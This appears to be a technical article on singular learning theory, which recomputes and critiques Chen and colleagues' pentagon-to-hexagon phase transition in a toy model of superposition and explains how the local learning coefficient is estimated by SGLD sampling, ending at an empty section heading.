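# Toy models of superposition and grokking as tests of singular learning theory

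## Superposition, grokking and the free energy formula

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for singular models, which are statistical models in which different parameter settings can give the same function. Neural networks are singular. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron (a unit that passes positive inputs on and turns negative ones into zero) and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the function the network computes. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory with his students and collaborators over some twenty years. Its main result describes how Bayesian learning weighs a solution's fit to the data against a precise measure of its complexity. As data accumulate, the favored solution can change to one of a quite different kind.

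Sudden changes also occur in ordinary training, where a network's performance can stay flat for a long time and then improve quickly. It is hard to check whether singular learning theory explains these changes in a large network, because nobody can list the solutions the network might adopt. The check is feasible in two small systems. One is a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. The other is a small network that learns arithmetic tables, but generalizes to unseen entries only long after it has fit the training data.

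### The toy model of superposition

Single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things at once. One explanation is that a network stores more features (recognisable properties of its input, such as a curve in a picture) than it has neurons, by letting the features overlap. This overlap is superposition. To get a case they could understand completely, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a tiny autoencoder, a network whose task is to reproduce its own input:

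f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of c numbers, one per feature. The matrix W has r rows and c columns, with r smaller than c, so Wx compresses the c features into r hidden numbers. The transpose Wᵀ expands these back to c numbers, the bias b shifts each of them, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column Wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden space. In the training data, a feature is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between input and output, weighted by feature importance.

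Without the ReLU, such a network can at best keep the r most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, sparse features can overlap with little added loss. Suppose only feature i is active. Output j should be zero, but it receives Wⱼ·Wᵢ times the value of feature i, plus its own bias. If that sum is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero and the overlap adds no loss. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. Errors arise mainly when two features are active together, which is rare at high sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features with two hidden dimensions. On dense data it kept two features at right angles and ignored three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

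The loss of these networks tends to fall in steps. Elhage and colleagues tracked a larger model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. During training, the share of a hidden dimension that each feature occupied jumped between fixed values. The loss dropped abruptly at the same moments, very slightly at one jump and more at the next. They suspected that the smooth loss curve of a big network is made of many small jumps like these, but did not pursue the idea.

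*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) takes sparsity to its limit, where exactly one feature is active in each input, and gives all features equal importance. The loss then has an explicit formula, and with two hidden dimensions many of its critical points are regular polygons. Training stalls at one polygon, then moves to another with lower loss. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version of the model with equal importance to find when some features drop out altogether.

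### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to fill in tables. In the table for addition modulo a prime p, the entry in row a and column b is a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. They used p = 97, so the table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, and the entry for 60 + 50 is 13. They trained the network on a random fraction of the entries and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, without any hint of order or size, so it can learn about the missing entries only from how the symbols combine in the training entries.

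Their best-known run used division instead of addition and trained on half the table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely moved before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking. For that run they chose settings that lengthen the delay, leaving out weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. In a comparison of training methods on another table, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other interventions.

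The delay before a network generalises depends heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training data hardly changed. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, worked out the algorithm inside a network that had grokked modular addition. In a later review of that work, Nanda wrote that people make too much of grokking as a guide to language models. He called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state", because with slightly less data the network only memorises, and with slightly more it generalises at once.

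A network can fit the training entries in two ways. A memorising solution stores them and fails on the others, while a generalising solution computes the answer and gets the whole table right. The puzzle is why a network switches from memorising to generalising when its training accuracy can no longer improve.

### The learning coefficient

SLT approaches both systems by asking how much room a solution has around it. Take a solution w* with loss L(w*), and measure the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε worse:

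V(ε) = volume of the set of w near w* with L(w) − L(w*) ≤ ε

The loss L here is the population loss, the average over all possible data and not over one training set. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows a law of the form

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient of the solution, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced this local version of a quantity that Watanabe had defined for a model as a whole. Multiplying the tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ, up to the logarithm. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the same scaling in terms of the bits of information needed to pick out the low-loss settings from all the others. Each halving of the tolerance adds about λ bits. A low λ therefore means a simple solution, whose weights can be quite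 imprecise without raising the loss much.

Three small examples show how the exponent behaves.

For a single parameter w with loss w², the values of w with loss at most ε run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

If the loss is w⁴ instead of w², the interval where the loss is below ε has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The interval is wider because w⁴ is flatter near its minimum. At ε = 0.0001, it is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴.

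The loss w₁²w₂², with both parameters between −1 and 1, is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross. The near-optimal settings, with loss at most ε, satisfy |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε and cover an area of 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). For small ε this area is approximately proportional to √ε · log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The extra logarithm comes from the centre, where the two lines of the cross meet. Elsewhere on the cross, λ is still 1/2 but m is 1.

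Classical statistics would measure this by counting parameters. If the loss around the best setting is quadratic in all d directions, the volume shrinks as ε^(d/2) and λ equals d/2, half the parameter count. Half the count is correct for w², but it is twice the true λ for w⁴, which also has one parameter, and for w₁²w₂², where half the count is 1 and λ is 1/2. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview with a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, Filan drew out a rule that covers many cases. If the loss near a solution looks like a sum of D′ squares, then λ is D′/2, however many parameters the model has. With ten parameters and eight squares, λ is 4, because the other two directions don't change the loss.

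Redundant parameters thus add nothing to complexity, and different solutions within one network can have different complexities. The second property is what matters for transitions. The transformers of Power and colleagues had about 400,000 parameters outside their embeddings, so measuring complexity as half the parameter count gives 200,000 whether the network memorises or generalises. The learning coefficient might distinguish the two solutions, if researchers can calculate it or, more often, estimate it by random sampling around the trained weights.

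### Free energy and the swap between phases

Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a spread of initial belief over parameter settings. Each new data point multiplies the weight of every setting by the probability which that setting gave to the point. After n samples the weight of w is proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w)) · φ(w), where Lₙ is the average loss on those samples. This distribution is the posterior. Divide the parameter space into regions, each dominated by one kind of solution, and call each region a phase. The free energy of a phase is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight, so the phase with the lowest free energy dominates. Watanabe's theory gives, for large n,

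F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

with L and λ taken at the best solution in the phase.

A rough argument shows where λ comes from. Weight falls exponentially with n times the loss, so any setting whose loss exceeds the phase's lowest loss L by much more than 1/n has negligible weight. The remaining settings occupy a volume V(1/n) of about C · n^(−λ), and each has weight close to exp(−nL). The negative logarithm of volume times weight is then nL + λ log n − log C. The multiplicity m adds a further term, −(m−1) log log n, which grows so slowly that Chen and colleagues include it in the constant.

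*Math for AI safety* (2026) says the rigorous version of the free energy formula requires the model's functions to be real-analytic (locally expressible as power series) and a mild bound on variance. The ReLU can violate the first condition. Chen and colleagues found that the loss of their toy model was analytic at many of the solutions of interest, but not at the four-cornered polygons.

The first term, nL, penalises misfit and grows in proportion to the data, so each further sample multiplies the weight of the phase by roughly exp(−L). The term λ log n penalises the need for precise parameters. More data rule out more of the neighbourhood around the best setting, and that neighbourhood shrinks faster for a solution with a high λ. The constant c collects what does not depend on n, mainly how much weight the prior put on the phase. It becomes negligible as n goes to infinity, but Murfet told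 Filan that in the toy model it is not negligible at the sample sizes used in the experiments.

To compare two phases α and β, write ΔL for the loss of β minus that of α, and Δλ and Δc likewise. Their free energies are equal when

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

The n that solves this equation is the critical sample size, n_cr. One phase has more posterior weight when n is below n_cr, and the other has more when n is above it. This switch is a Bayesian transition.

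As a made-up example, let β be the more accurate and more complex phase, with ΔL = −0.01, Δλ = 1 and Δc = 0. The preferred phase changes where n / log n = 100, at n ≈ 647. At 200 samples, the better fit lowers β's free energy relative to the simple phase by only 2 units and the extra complexity raises it by 5.3, so the posterior odds favour the simple phase by about 27 to 1. At 2,000 samples, the better fit lowers it by 20 units and the extra complexity raises it by 7.6, so the odds favour the complex phase by more than 200,000 to 1. Increasing n can favour the more complex phase because the gain from a better fit grows like n, while the complexity penalty grows only like log n.

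In the same example, the transition is steep but hardly sudden. The complex phase's share of the combined weight rises from about 4% at 200 samples to about 96% at 1,000. The constant also affects when the phases swap, and setting Δc = 2 moves that point from 647 samples to about 878.

The equation does not always have a solution. If β has the lower loss, the lower λ and the lower constant, it dominates at every n, so no transition occurs. If the constants are equal and β has the lower loss, a transition to β requires Δλ to be positive. Chen and colleagues also show that, in a chain of transitions with equal constants, each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the one before. The L and λ of each phase therefore limit which sequences of phases can occur.

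When two phases have equal loss, however, ΔL is zero and the posterior weight shifts to the phase with the lower λ as n grows, so a transition runs towards the simpler solution. *Patterning* (2026) describes this case, in which λ determines which of several equally good algorithms the posterior favours. Grokking matches it only loosely. Memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training set, but a memorising solution is tied to a particular training set, so adding samples changes the solution itself as well as its weight.

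All of this depends on applying, at some finite n, a formula that holds for large n. Chen and colleagues say that how large n has to be is an empirical question.

### Samples and training steps

The n in the free energy formula is the number of training samples, not the number of training steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss on small batches drawn from the training set. In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues went through 1,000 training samples 4,500 times in batches of 20. That took 225,000 steps, but n was 1,000 throughout, so every term in the free energy stayed the same. In Power and colleagues' long training run, n was likewise fixed at half the table, so the posterior did not change while the network went from memorising to generalising.

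Chen and colleagues distinguish Bayesian transitions from dynamical transitions, which are sudden moves from one plateau to another during training, at fixed data. They see no necessary relation between the two. The posterior can shift from one phase to another even when the phases are too far apart in parameter space, or separated by too high a ridge, for SGD to move between them. In their toy model, one transition between polygons appeared in the posterior but in none of their training runs. They do conjecture that behind every dynamical transition there is a Bayesian transition between the same two phases, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Even if this is true, it only matches up the phases and doesn't relate the sample size at which the posterior switches to the training step at which SGD does.

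Murfet told Filan that it is "not a theoretically justified step at this point" to expect SGD, which sees more and more examples as it runs, to resemble a posterior that receives more and more samples. Other writers take this step without comment. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) presents the formula as an account of what a network minimises during training, which goes well beyond what Watanabe proved. *Math for AI safety* still lists as a central open question whether the geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

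Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" in a third sense. They compared ways of storing two features in one hidden dimension while varying how sparse and how important the features were. At certain values, the best arrangement switches from dropping a feature to storing both in opposite directions. This switch happens as the data distribution changes, and its definition doesn't involve sample size or training time.

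### How SLT reached alignment research

Most people who cite SLT in discussions of AI came to it through alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and few of them had heard of it before 2023. Murfet, an algebraic geometer, told Filan that when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel first asked him what the theory could offer alignment, he said it was not useful. By the middle of 2023 he had changed his mind and begun to think that phases and transitions might show how structure forms inside a network, much as developmental biology studies how it forms in an embryo. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students turned this idea into a research programme called developmental interpretability, and a week of lectures that summer attracted newcomers, including Filan. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a series of posts on the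 Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, presented the theory as a framework for phase transitions and suggested applying it to the work on superposition and grokking. It also acknowledged that there was not yet an agreed theory connecting these topics.

The free energy formula describes how learning changes with the number of samples, whereas training proceeds in steps. Researchers usually bridge this gap by treating the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model and measuring that model. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to networks that model physical systems. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from reward, and reports that shifts in their behaviour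 coincide with rapid increases in the estimated learning coefficient.

### What would count as a prediction

A rapid increase in an estimate during a transition is interesting, but people observe it only after the transition has occurred. A stronger test is whether the theory fixes in advance which phases follow each other, the amount of data at which one replaces the other, and the training step at which this happens. A claim is a prediction only if its inputs were settled without looking at the transition. For example, deriving L, λ and the constant for two phases from the definition of the model, solving for n_cr, and only then sampling the posterior gives a prediction that could fail. Training a network, watching the loss drop, and measuring λ on either side of the drop gives a description. Much work falls in between, for instance when researchers identify the phases by inspecting trained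 networks and then calculate the sample size from the formula. The free energy formula includes the phases and the amount of data but not the training step, so any claim about timing needs an assumption about how gradient descent moves.

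## Polygon solutions in the superposition model: calculation and posterior sampling

In the toy model with two hidden dimensions, nearly every term of the free energy formula can be derived from the model's definition. Chen and colleagues calculated the loss and learning coefficient of several polygons, solved for the sample size at which the posterior should switch from one to another, and then sampled the posterior to check. For six features, they predicted a switch from a pentagon to a hexagon at a sample size of 601, and in their posterior samples it occurred between 600 and 700. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the calculation depends on a constant they had to assume and on a factor of one half that appears in their likelihood but not in their loss.

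### The loss as a formula

In the high-sparsity limit only one feature is active in each input, so the network can make only two kinds of error. It can reproduce the active feature badly, or it can leak, giving a positive output for a feature that is inactive. Averaging over the active feature, which is equally likely to be any of the c features, and over its value x, which is uniform between 0 and 1, gives

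L = (1/c) · [ Σᵢ ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(|Wᵢ|²x + bᵢ))² dx + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∫₀¹ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ x + bⱼ)² dx ]

The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is the leakage from feature i into output j. The input to each ReLU is linear in x, so each integral has an elementary answer. If the overlap p = Wᵢ·Wⱼ is positive and the bias bⱼ lies between −p and 0, the leakage term is (p + bⱼ)³/(3p). If p is zero or negative and the bias is negative, there is no leakage. A feature that the network ignores, with a zero column and a negative bias, contributes ∫x² dx = 1/3.

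With six features, the pentagon solution arranges five columns of W in a regular pentagon and ignores the sixth feature. Each of the five columns has length 1.170 and bias −0.282. Neighbouring columns are 72° apart and have an overlap of 0.423. When one feature has value x, its neighbour's output is 0.423x − 0.282 before the ReLU, which is positive only if x exceeds about 0.67. Each such leak adds 0.0022 to the loss on average. Columns that are not neighbours are 144° apart, so their overlap is negative and they don't leak. The error on the active feature itself is about 0.0114. With two leaks, each of the five features therefore contributes about 0.0158, while the ignored one contributes 0.3333. The average over all six is 0.06874, and about four fifths of it comes from the ignored feature.

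In a hexagon, neighbouring columns are 60° apart, closer than in the pentagon. The columns lengthen to 1.321, and the biases fall to −0.618 to suppress the extra interference. The loss for each feature is 0.04819, three times that of a represented feature in the pentagon. The hexagon still has the lower average loss because it represents all six features and spreads the error over them.

### Why the solutions are polygons

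A critical point of the loss is a parameter setting at which every partial derivative is zero. Chen and colleagues used the symmetry of regular polygons to prove that they are critical points. They started with a polygon with as many corners as there are features, and made all column lengths equal, all biases equal and all angles between neighbouring columns equal. By symmetry, the loss has the same derivative with respect to every length, and likewise for every bias. So the conditions on lengths and biases reduce to two polynomial equations in two unknowns, the common length and the common bias.

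The angles need a separate argument because they must add up to a full turn, so they cannot all vary independently. At a critical point under this constraint, the derivatives with respect to the angles must all be equal, which the symmetry also guarantees.

Chen and colleagues checked numerically whether the two polynomial equations have a solution with a positive length and a negative bias. They found solutions for five, six, seven and eight corners, but none for any number of corners from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four. They conjecture that for more than eight features, no regular polygon using all of them is a critical point unless their number is a multiple of four. So the pattern of a pentagon for five features and a hexagon for six does not continue indefinitely.

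A polygon remains a critical point when the model has spare features. If the extra columns are zero and their biases are negative, the loss near that point is the original polygon's loss, rescaled, plus a constant for each ignored feature. The constants don't affect the derivatives, so the model with six features has a pentagon as well as a hexagon.

With six features, Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points and do not claim that the list is complete. One variant of the pentagon, the 5⁺-gon, has a positive bias on the output for the feature it ignores. The network still has no column for that feature, but it always outputs 1/12 instead of zero. This is the best constant guess, since the feature is active one time in six and has an average value of one half when it is. The positive bias lowers the loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180.

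Squares have columns of length 1, zero biases and right angles, so they reproduce four features perfectly and lose the other two. With six features, their loss is 2/18, or 0.111. Other squares have "dead" corners, where the bias is so negative that the output is always zero. If all four corners are dead, the network outputs zero for every input, and so does every nearby parameter setting. The loss is therefore locally constant and λ is 0, the lowest possible complexity.

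### Counting free directions

Chen and colleagues derived exact values of λ for the three solutions that matter most in the six-feature model.

| Solution | What the network does with the sixth feature | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (5-gon) | Ignores it | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | Always guesses its average value | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon (6-gon) | Represents it | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

These values come from the rule that λ is half the number of squares when the loss looks like a sum of squares. The model has 18 parameters, two for each of the six columns plus six biases. Rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss rises quadratically in only 17 directions, and λ is 17/2 = 8.5.

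The pentagon can also rotate, and it has three more free directions. The output for the sixth feature is always zero, so its bias can be any sufficiently negative number and its column any sufficiently short vector in the plane without changing the loss. The loss rises in the other 14 directions, so λ is 7. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes the sixth feature's bias and the two entries of its column. Each of these three parameters adds 1/2 to λ, so λ rises by 3/2.

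The 5⁺-gon also fixes them, since its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and its sixth column must be zero. It therefore has the same λ as the hexagon, even though it represents one fewer feature. Classical parameter counting would give all of these solutions a complexity of 9.

The counting works because these solutions are minimally singular, meaning that the loss around them rises quadratically in every direction except those along which it stays constant. Chen and colleagues note that the free energy formula can be derived in such cases with simpler techniques than Watanabe's. The pentagon and hexagon are therefore a good test of whether effective complexity governs the posterior, but they hardly test the harder algebraic geometry in the theory.

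λ is harder to calculate for squares because neighbouring columns are exactly at right angles, which is the boundary between leaking and not leaking. The formula for the loss changes across this boundary, so the loss has a first derivative there but no consistent second derivative. With four features, counting separately on each side of the boundary gives λ = 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the side. For squares in the six-feature model there is no derived value, and Chen and colleagues used estimates from random sampling, such as 5.3 for the standard square.

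### Predicting the switch from pentagon to hexagon

The hexagon fits better and the pentagon is simpler, so the free energy formula predicts a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon as n grows. From the table, ΔL = 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055, and Δλ = 8.5 − 7 = 1.5.

The constant Δc is difficult to calculate because, as Chen and colleagues write, the constant terms are not well understood. They assumed that the prior contributes most. Their prior was a standard normal distribution on every parameter, with density proportional to exp(−½|w|²), so a solution with parameters w has a penalty of ½|w|². The hexagon has longer columns and larger biases than the pentagon, so its penalty is higher, at 6.37767 against 3.62417, which gives Δc = 2.7535. The pentagon's figure is a lower bound, because its free sixth bias adds to the penalty as it becomes more negative.

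The equation for the critical sample size is then

−0.02055 n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0

and its solution is n_cr = 601. At that point, the hexagon's better fit is worth 12.35 units of free energy. Its higher λ costs 9.60 and its larger weights cost 2.75, which cancels the gain.

Without the constant Δc, the equation puts the switch at about 445 samples. Near 601 samples, each additional unit of Δc delays the switch by about 55 samples. A switch between 600 and 700 corresponds to a Δc between about 2.7 and 4.6, so the assumed value is only just inside the range that fits the experiment.

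Replacing λ by half the number of parameters makes a bigger difference. Both solutions would then have a complexity of 9, so Δλ would be zero and only the prior could delay the switch to the hexagon. With the same Δc, the switch would come at about 134 samples. If Δc were also zero, the posterior would favor the hexagon at every sample size.

The formula also predicts that the 5⁺-gon is never the preferred solution. It has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, and its smaller weights favour it over the hexagon only below about 200 samples. It overtakes the pentagon at around 1,600 samples, long after the hexagon has overtaken both.

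### Sampling the posterior

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew parameter settings from the posterior at a range of sample sizes. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which produces a chain of parameter settings that visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight if it runs long enough. NUTS uses the gradient of the posterior to make long moves instead of tiny random steps.

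For each n they generated 10 datasets. On each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 iterations of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 parameter settings per dataset. They sorted these settings into phases by plotting the six columns of W as points in the plane, then counting the corners of their convex hull and the number of positive biases. The convex hull is the outline that a rubber band would make around the points. For example, a setting with five corners and no positive bias counts as a pentagon.

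As the sample size n grew, the share of pentagons fell and the share of hexagons rose, and the two crossed between 600 and 700 samples. The 5⁺-gon appeared throughout, but always at much lower probability than the leading phase, as predicted.

According to the equation, the switch should be gradual, with odds of about 6 to 1 for the pentagon at 500 samples and about 6 to 1 for the hexagon at 700.

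The experiment also included easier cases. With four features, the square has zero loss and nothing can beat it, so the theory predicts that it leads at every n, as it did. With five features, the formula predicts a switch from the square to the pentagon, and the posterior samples showed one. This is a weak test of the timing because the square has four candidate values of λ, which put the switch anywhere from about n = 190 to n = 380 when the prior term is included. The theory also correctly predicted that a square with one positive bias would never lead, even though it has a lower loss than the standard square.

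### Where the sampling is unreliable

Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the results below 400 data samples. With so little data the posterior is spread out, and many posterior samples are far from any known critical point. The sorting rule still labels these samples, because any set of points has a convex hull, but the labels may mean little. Squares with dead corners also begin to take up a noticeable share of the posterior, and the main comparison of theory with experiment left them out.

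The values of λ for the squares add to this uncertainty. Chen and colleagues put the switch from a square with one positive bias to the pentagon at about 380 samples, taking the difference in λ to be 2. Their own sampling estimate of λ for that square is 5.76, with a standard deviation of 1.53. With that estimate, the difference is 1.24 and the switch moves to about 240 samples. The theory cannot predict much about the order of events in this range until someone derives λ for the squares.

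At large n, the posterior is so concentrated around each solution that a sampling chain rarely leaves the one where it started. At n = 4,000, most chains started near a 5⁺-gon and rarely escaped, so the measured share of hexagons depended mainly on how many chains started at one. The test is useful from roughly n = 400 to a little over n = 1,000, and the predicted switch falls within that range.

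The sorting rule is imperfect even in that window. Chen and colleagues checked it with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that similar points form clusters. Their similarity measure ignored rotations and relabelling of features, and they inspected examples from each cluster. At 500, 700 and 1,000 samples the clusters were close to known solutions, and the leading cluster changed from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700. They had to change the rule for the four-feature and five-feature models, because a square has biases of exactly zero and a slight disturbance makes some of them positive.

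### The missing factor of one half

The likelihood in the paper does not match the loss in the prediction. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−½|x − f(x,w)|²), so each data point contributes half its squared error to the exponent of the posterior, but Chen and colleagues use the whole squared error as the loss L in the free energy formula. They drop "terms constant with respect to w" when deriving L from the likelihood, but the factor of one half is not such a term, and including it halves ΔL.

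With the half restored, ΔL is −0.010275 and the same equation gives n_cr ≈ 1,317 instead of 601. Chen and colleagues state in their appendix on the sampling experiments that they used the likelihood with the half, but their theoretical curve uses the loss without it. The switch at 600–700 samples fits the equation without the half, which suggests that the sampling code may have left it out too.

Other evidence, however, suggests that the half was there. The half affects how steeply the posterior changes as well as when it switches, and the steepness does not depend on Δc. Without the half, the equation gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon at 1,000 samples, so only about two of the 3,000 sampled settings should be pentagons. But Chen and colleagues describe a visible minor cluster of pentagons at that sample size and report that all six chains visited phases other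 than the hexagon. With the half and a switch at 650, the odds at 1,000 would be about 19 to 1, and roughly 150 of the 3,000 settings would be pentagons. That fits the description much better, although chains that started near a pentagon and were slow to leave could produce the same result.

For the half to be compatible with a switch at 650, Δc would have to be about −3 instead of +2.75. This is a large gap, but the assumed constant leaves out at least two things. The first is the fraction of the prior that the pentagon's free directions cover. Chen and colleagues' bounds require its sixth column to be shorter than about 0.53, and shorter still if the bias is close to zero. Only about 6% of the prior on the column and bias satisfies this. Including this restriction raises the pentagon's free energy by about 2.8, which brings Δc close to zero. The switch then comes at about 440 samples without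 the half and about 1,000 with it, and the observed value lies between the two. The constant also leaves out the curvature of the loss around each polygon, which could move either number by hundreds of samples.

The published evidence does not show which likelihood the sampler used, though the code that Chen and colleagues list with the paper should. If the posterior included the factor of one half, the match between 601 and the observed switch is partly an accident, because a loss twice as large as it should have been compensated for a constant that was too high.

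### What was fixed before the sampling

The losses and learning coefficients of the pentagon, 5⁺-gon and hexagon are the most certain inputs to the prediction, because they follow from the definition of the model without any measurement of the posterior. The main qualitative prediction also rests on them. It is that the posterior favours the pentagon at moderate n, although the hexagon fits better, and then switches to the hexagon as n grows. Sampling could have shown the hexagon favoured throughout the reliable window, but it didn't, and this result holds with or without the factor of one half.

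The choice of phases to compare was less independent of the sampling. Chen and colleagues write that they could derive exact learning coefficients for the polygons "most commonly encountered" in their sampling, so they at least used the samples to see which solutions were worth analyzing. This doesn't bias the values of L and λ, but the theory did not provide a complete list of candidates in advance. Finding that list would be the hard part of doing the same analysis for any other network.

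The prior term is also calculated, but using it as the whole constant is an assumption. Chen and colleagues do not report whether they made this assumption before seeing where the switch occurred. The prediction of 601 depends on it, and an equally reasonable treatment of the constant gives a noticeably different number. The theory fixed in advance only the direction of the switch and its rough scale, between several hundred and a little over a thousand samples, so the agreement to within a hundred samples deserves much less weight.

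### Later work on phases in the same model

*Emergent phases of superposition* (September 2026) maps phases in the toy model at a very different scale. Its main experiments use 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at once, and vary the width, the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow models, some features have columns of substantial length and the others have columns close to zero, even though all the features are statistically identical. The study calls this the partial representation phase. As the width grows, the share of represented features rises continuously, reaching 100% at a critical width. The model then enters the full representation phase, in which every feature has a column of nearly the same length.

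The explanation compares two costs. Ignoring a feature costs a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the width. Representing it costs something because of interference from other active features, and that cost falls as the width grows and the columns overlap less. The switch comes when the two costs are comparable. With n features in total and E active on average, this gives a critical width proportional to

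E · log(n/E)

where n counts features, not training samples. The formula leaves a constant of proportionality that depends on how strongly the feature values vary. To get there, the study treats the columns as random directions whose interference behaves like Gaussian noise, and then chooses the number of represented features that minimises the loss. Trained networks followed the predicted scaling. When some features are active more often than others, the network represents the frequent ones first, and full representation needs a greater width.

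This derivation doesn't use SLT. It has no posterior, learning coefficient or free energy, and it cites Chen and colleagues only for the geometry of small cases. It doesn't repeat their sampling, so it is not evidence for or against the switch at 600–700 samples. Both studies do bear on the choice between partial and full representations, since a pentagon in the six-feature model is partial and a hexagon is full. If the posterior depended on loss alone, it would favour the hexagon at any sample size. It favours the pentagon at smaller n because of terms that SLT adds and a loss-minimising account leaves out.

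## How the learning coefficient is estimated in a trained network

Chen and colleagues could find λ for the pentagon and hexagon by counting free directions, which they identified using symmetry and an explicit formula for the loss. Trained networks rarely have either, so researchers estimate λ by random sampling. The standard method comes from *The Local Learning Coefficient*, which Edmund Lau and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in 2025. The method perturbs the trained parameters, measures how much the loss rises on average, and converts the rise into an estimate, λ̂.

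### The algorithm

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with random noise added to every step. Without the noise, the parameters would settle at a minimum. With the right amount of it they keep wandering and roughly sample the posterior. An estimate takes four steps:

1. Start at the trained parameters w* and record their average loss Lₙ(w*) on the n training samples.
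2. Repeatedly update w ← w − (ε/2) · [nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise. Here ε is the step size, ∇L is the gradient on a small random batch, and the noise has variance ε in each parameter.
3. Discard the early part of the chain, called the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Compute λ̂ = nβ · (average loss − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The γ term pulls the sampler back towards w*, like a spring. λ describes only the neighbourhood of w*, so the estimate would be wrong if the sampler drifted into another. The inverse temperature β weakens the loss relative to the noise, so the sampler explores more widely than it would under the ordinary posterior. The algorithm reuses the batch losses from the gradient calculations, so each sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step.

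### Why the rise in loss gives λ

With the loss weakened by β, the free energy of the neighbourhood is

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL(w)) dw ≈ nβL(w*) + λ log(nβ) + c

Now differentiate with respect to β. The derivative of the integral expression is the average of nL(w) over the sampler's distribution, and the derivative of the right-hand side is nL(w*) + λ/β. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

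λ ≈ nβ · (average of L(w) − L(w*))

This holds for any β that keeps nβ large. The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe, who proved that it makes the estimate unbiased as n goes to infinity, under the usual conditions of the theory.

The one-parameter examples from earlier show the arithmetic. With 1,000 samples, log n is 6.9 and nβ is about 145. For the loss w², the sampler's points typically lie about 0.06 from the minimum and their average loss is 0.00345. Multiplying that by 145 gives an estimate of 0.5. For w⁴, the typical distance is about 0.17, the average loss is 0.00173, and the estimate is 0.25. Both estimates match the exact values.

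These figures leave out the spring. With γ = 1, the estimates are 0.498 and 0.243, which is close enough. With γ = 100, they fall to 0.37 and 0.03. A strong pull makes every minimum look simpler than it is, and distorts the flat ones most. For these two losses the error disappears as n grows, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* only conjectures that the version with the spring always recovers λ, and doesn't settle what conditions γ must meet. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) similarly points out that using a local coefficient requires choosing a scale around the parameters.

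Chains must be long because individual readings are noisy. When the loss follows the simple volume law, one reading of nβ times the excess loss has standard deviation √λ. For a hexagon, with λ = 8.5, the standard deviation is 2.9, so a standard error of 0.3 requires roughly 100 independent readings. Successive steps of a chain are far from independent, so the chain needs many more than 100 steps.

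### Checks on networks with a known answer

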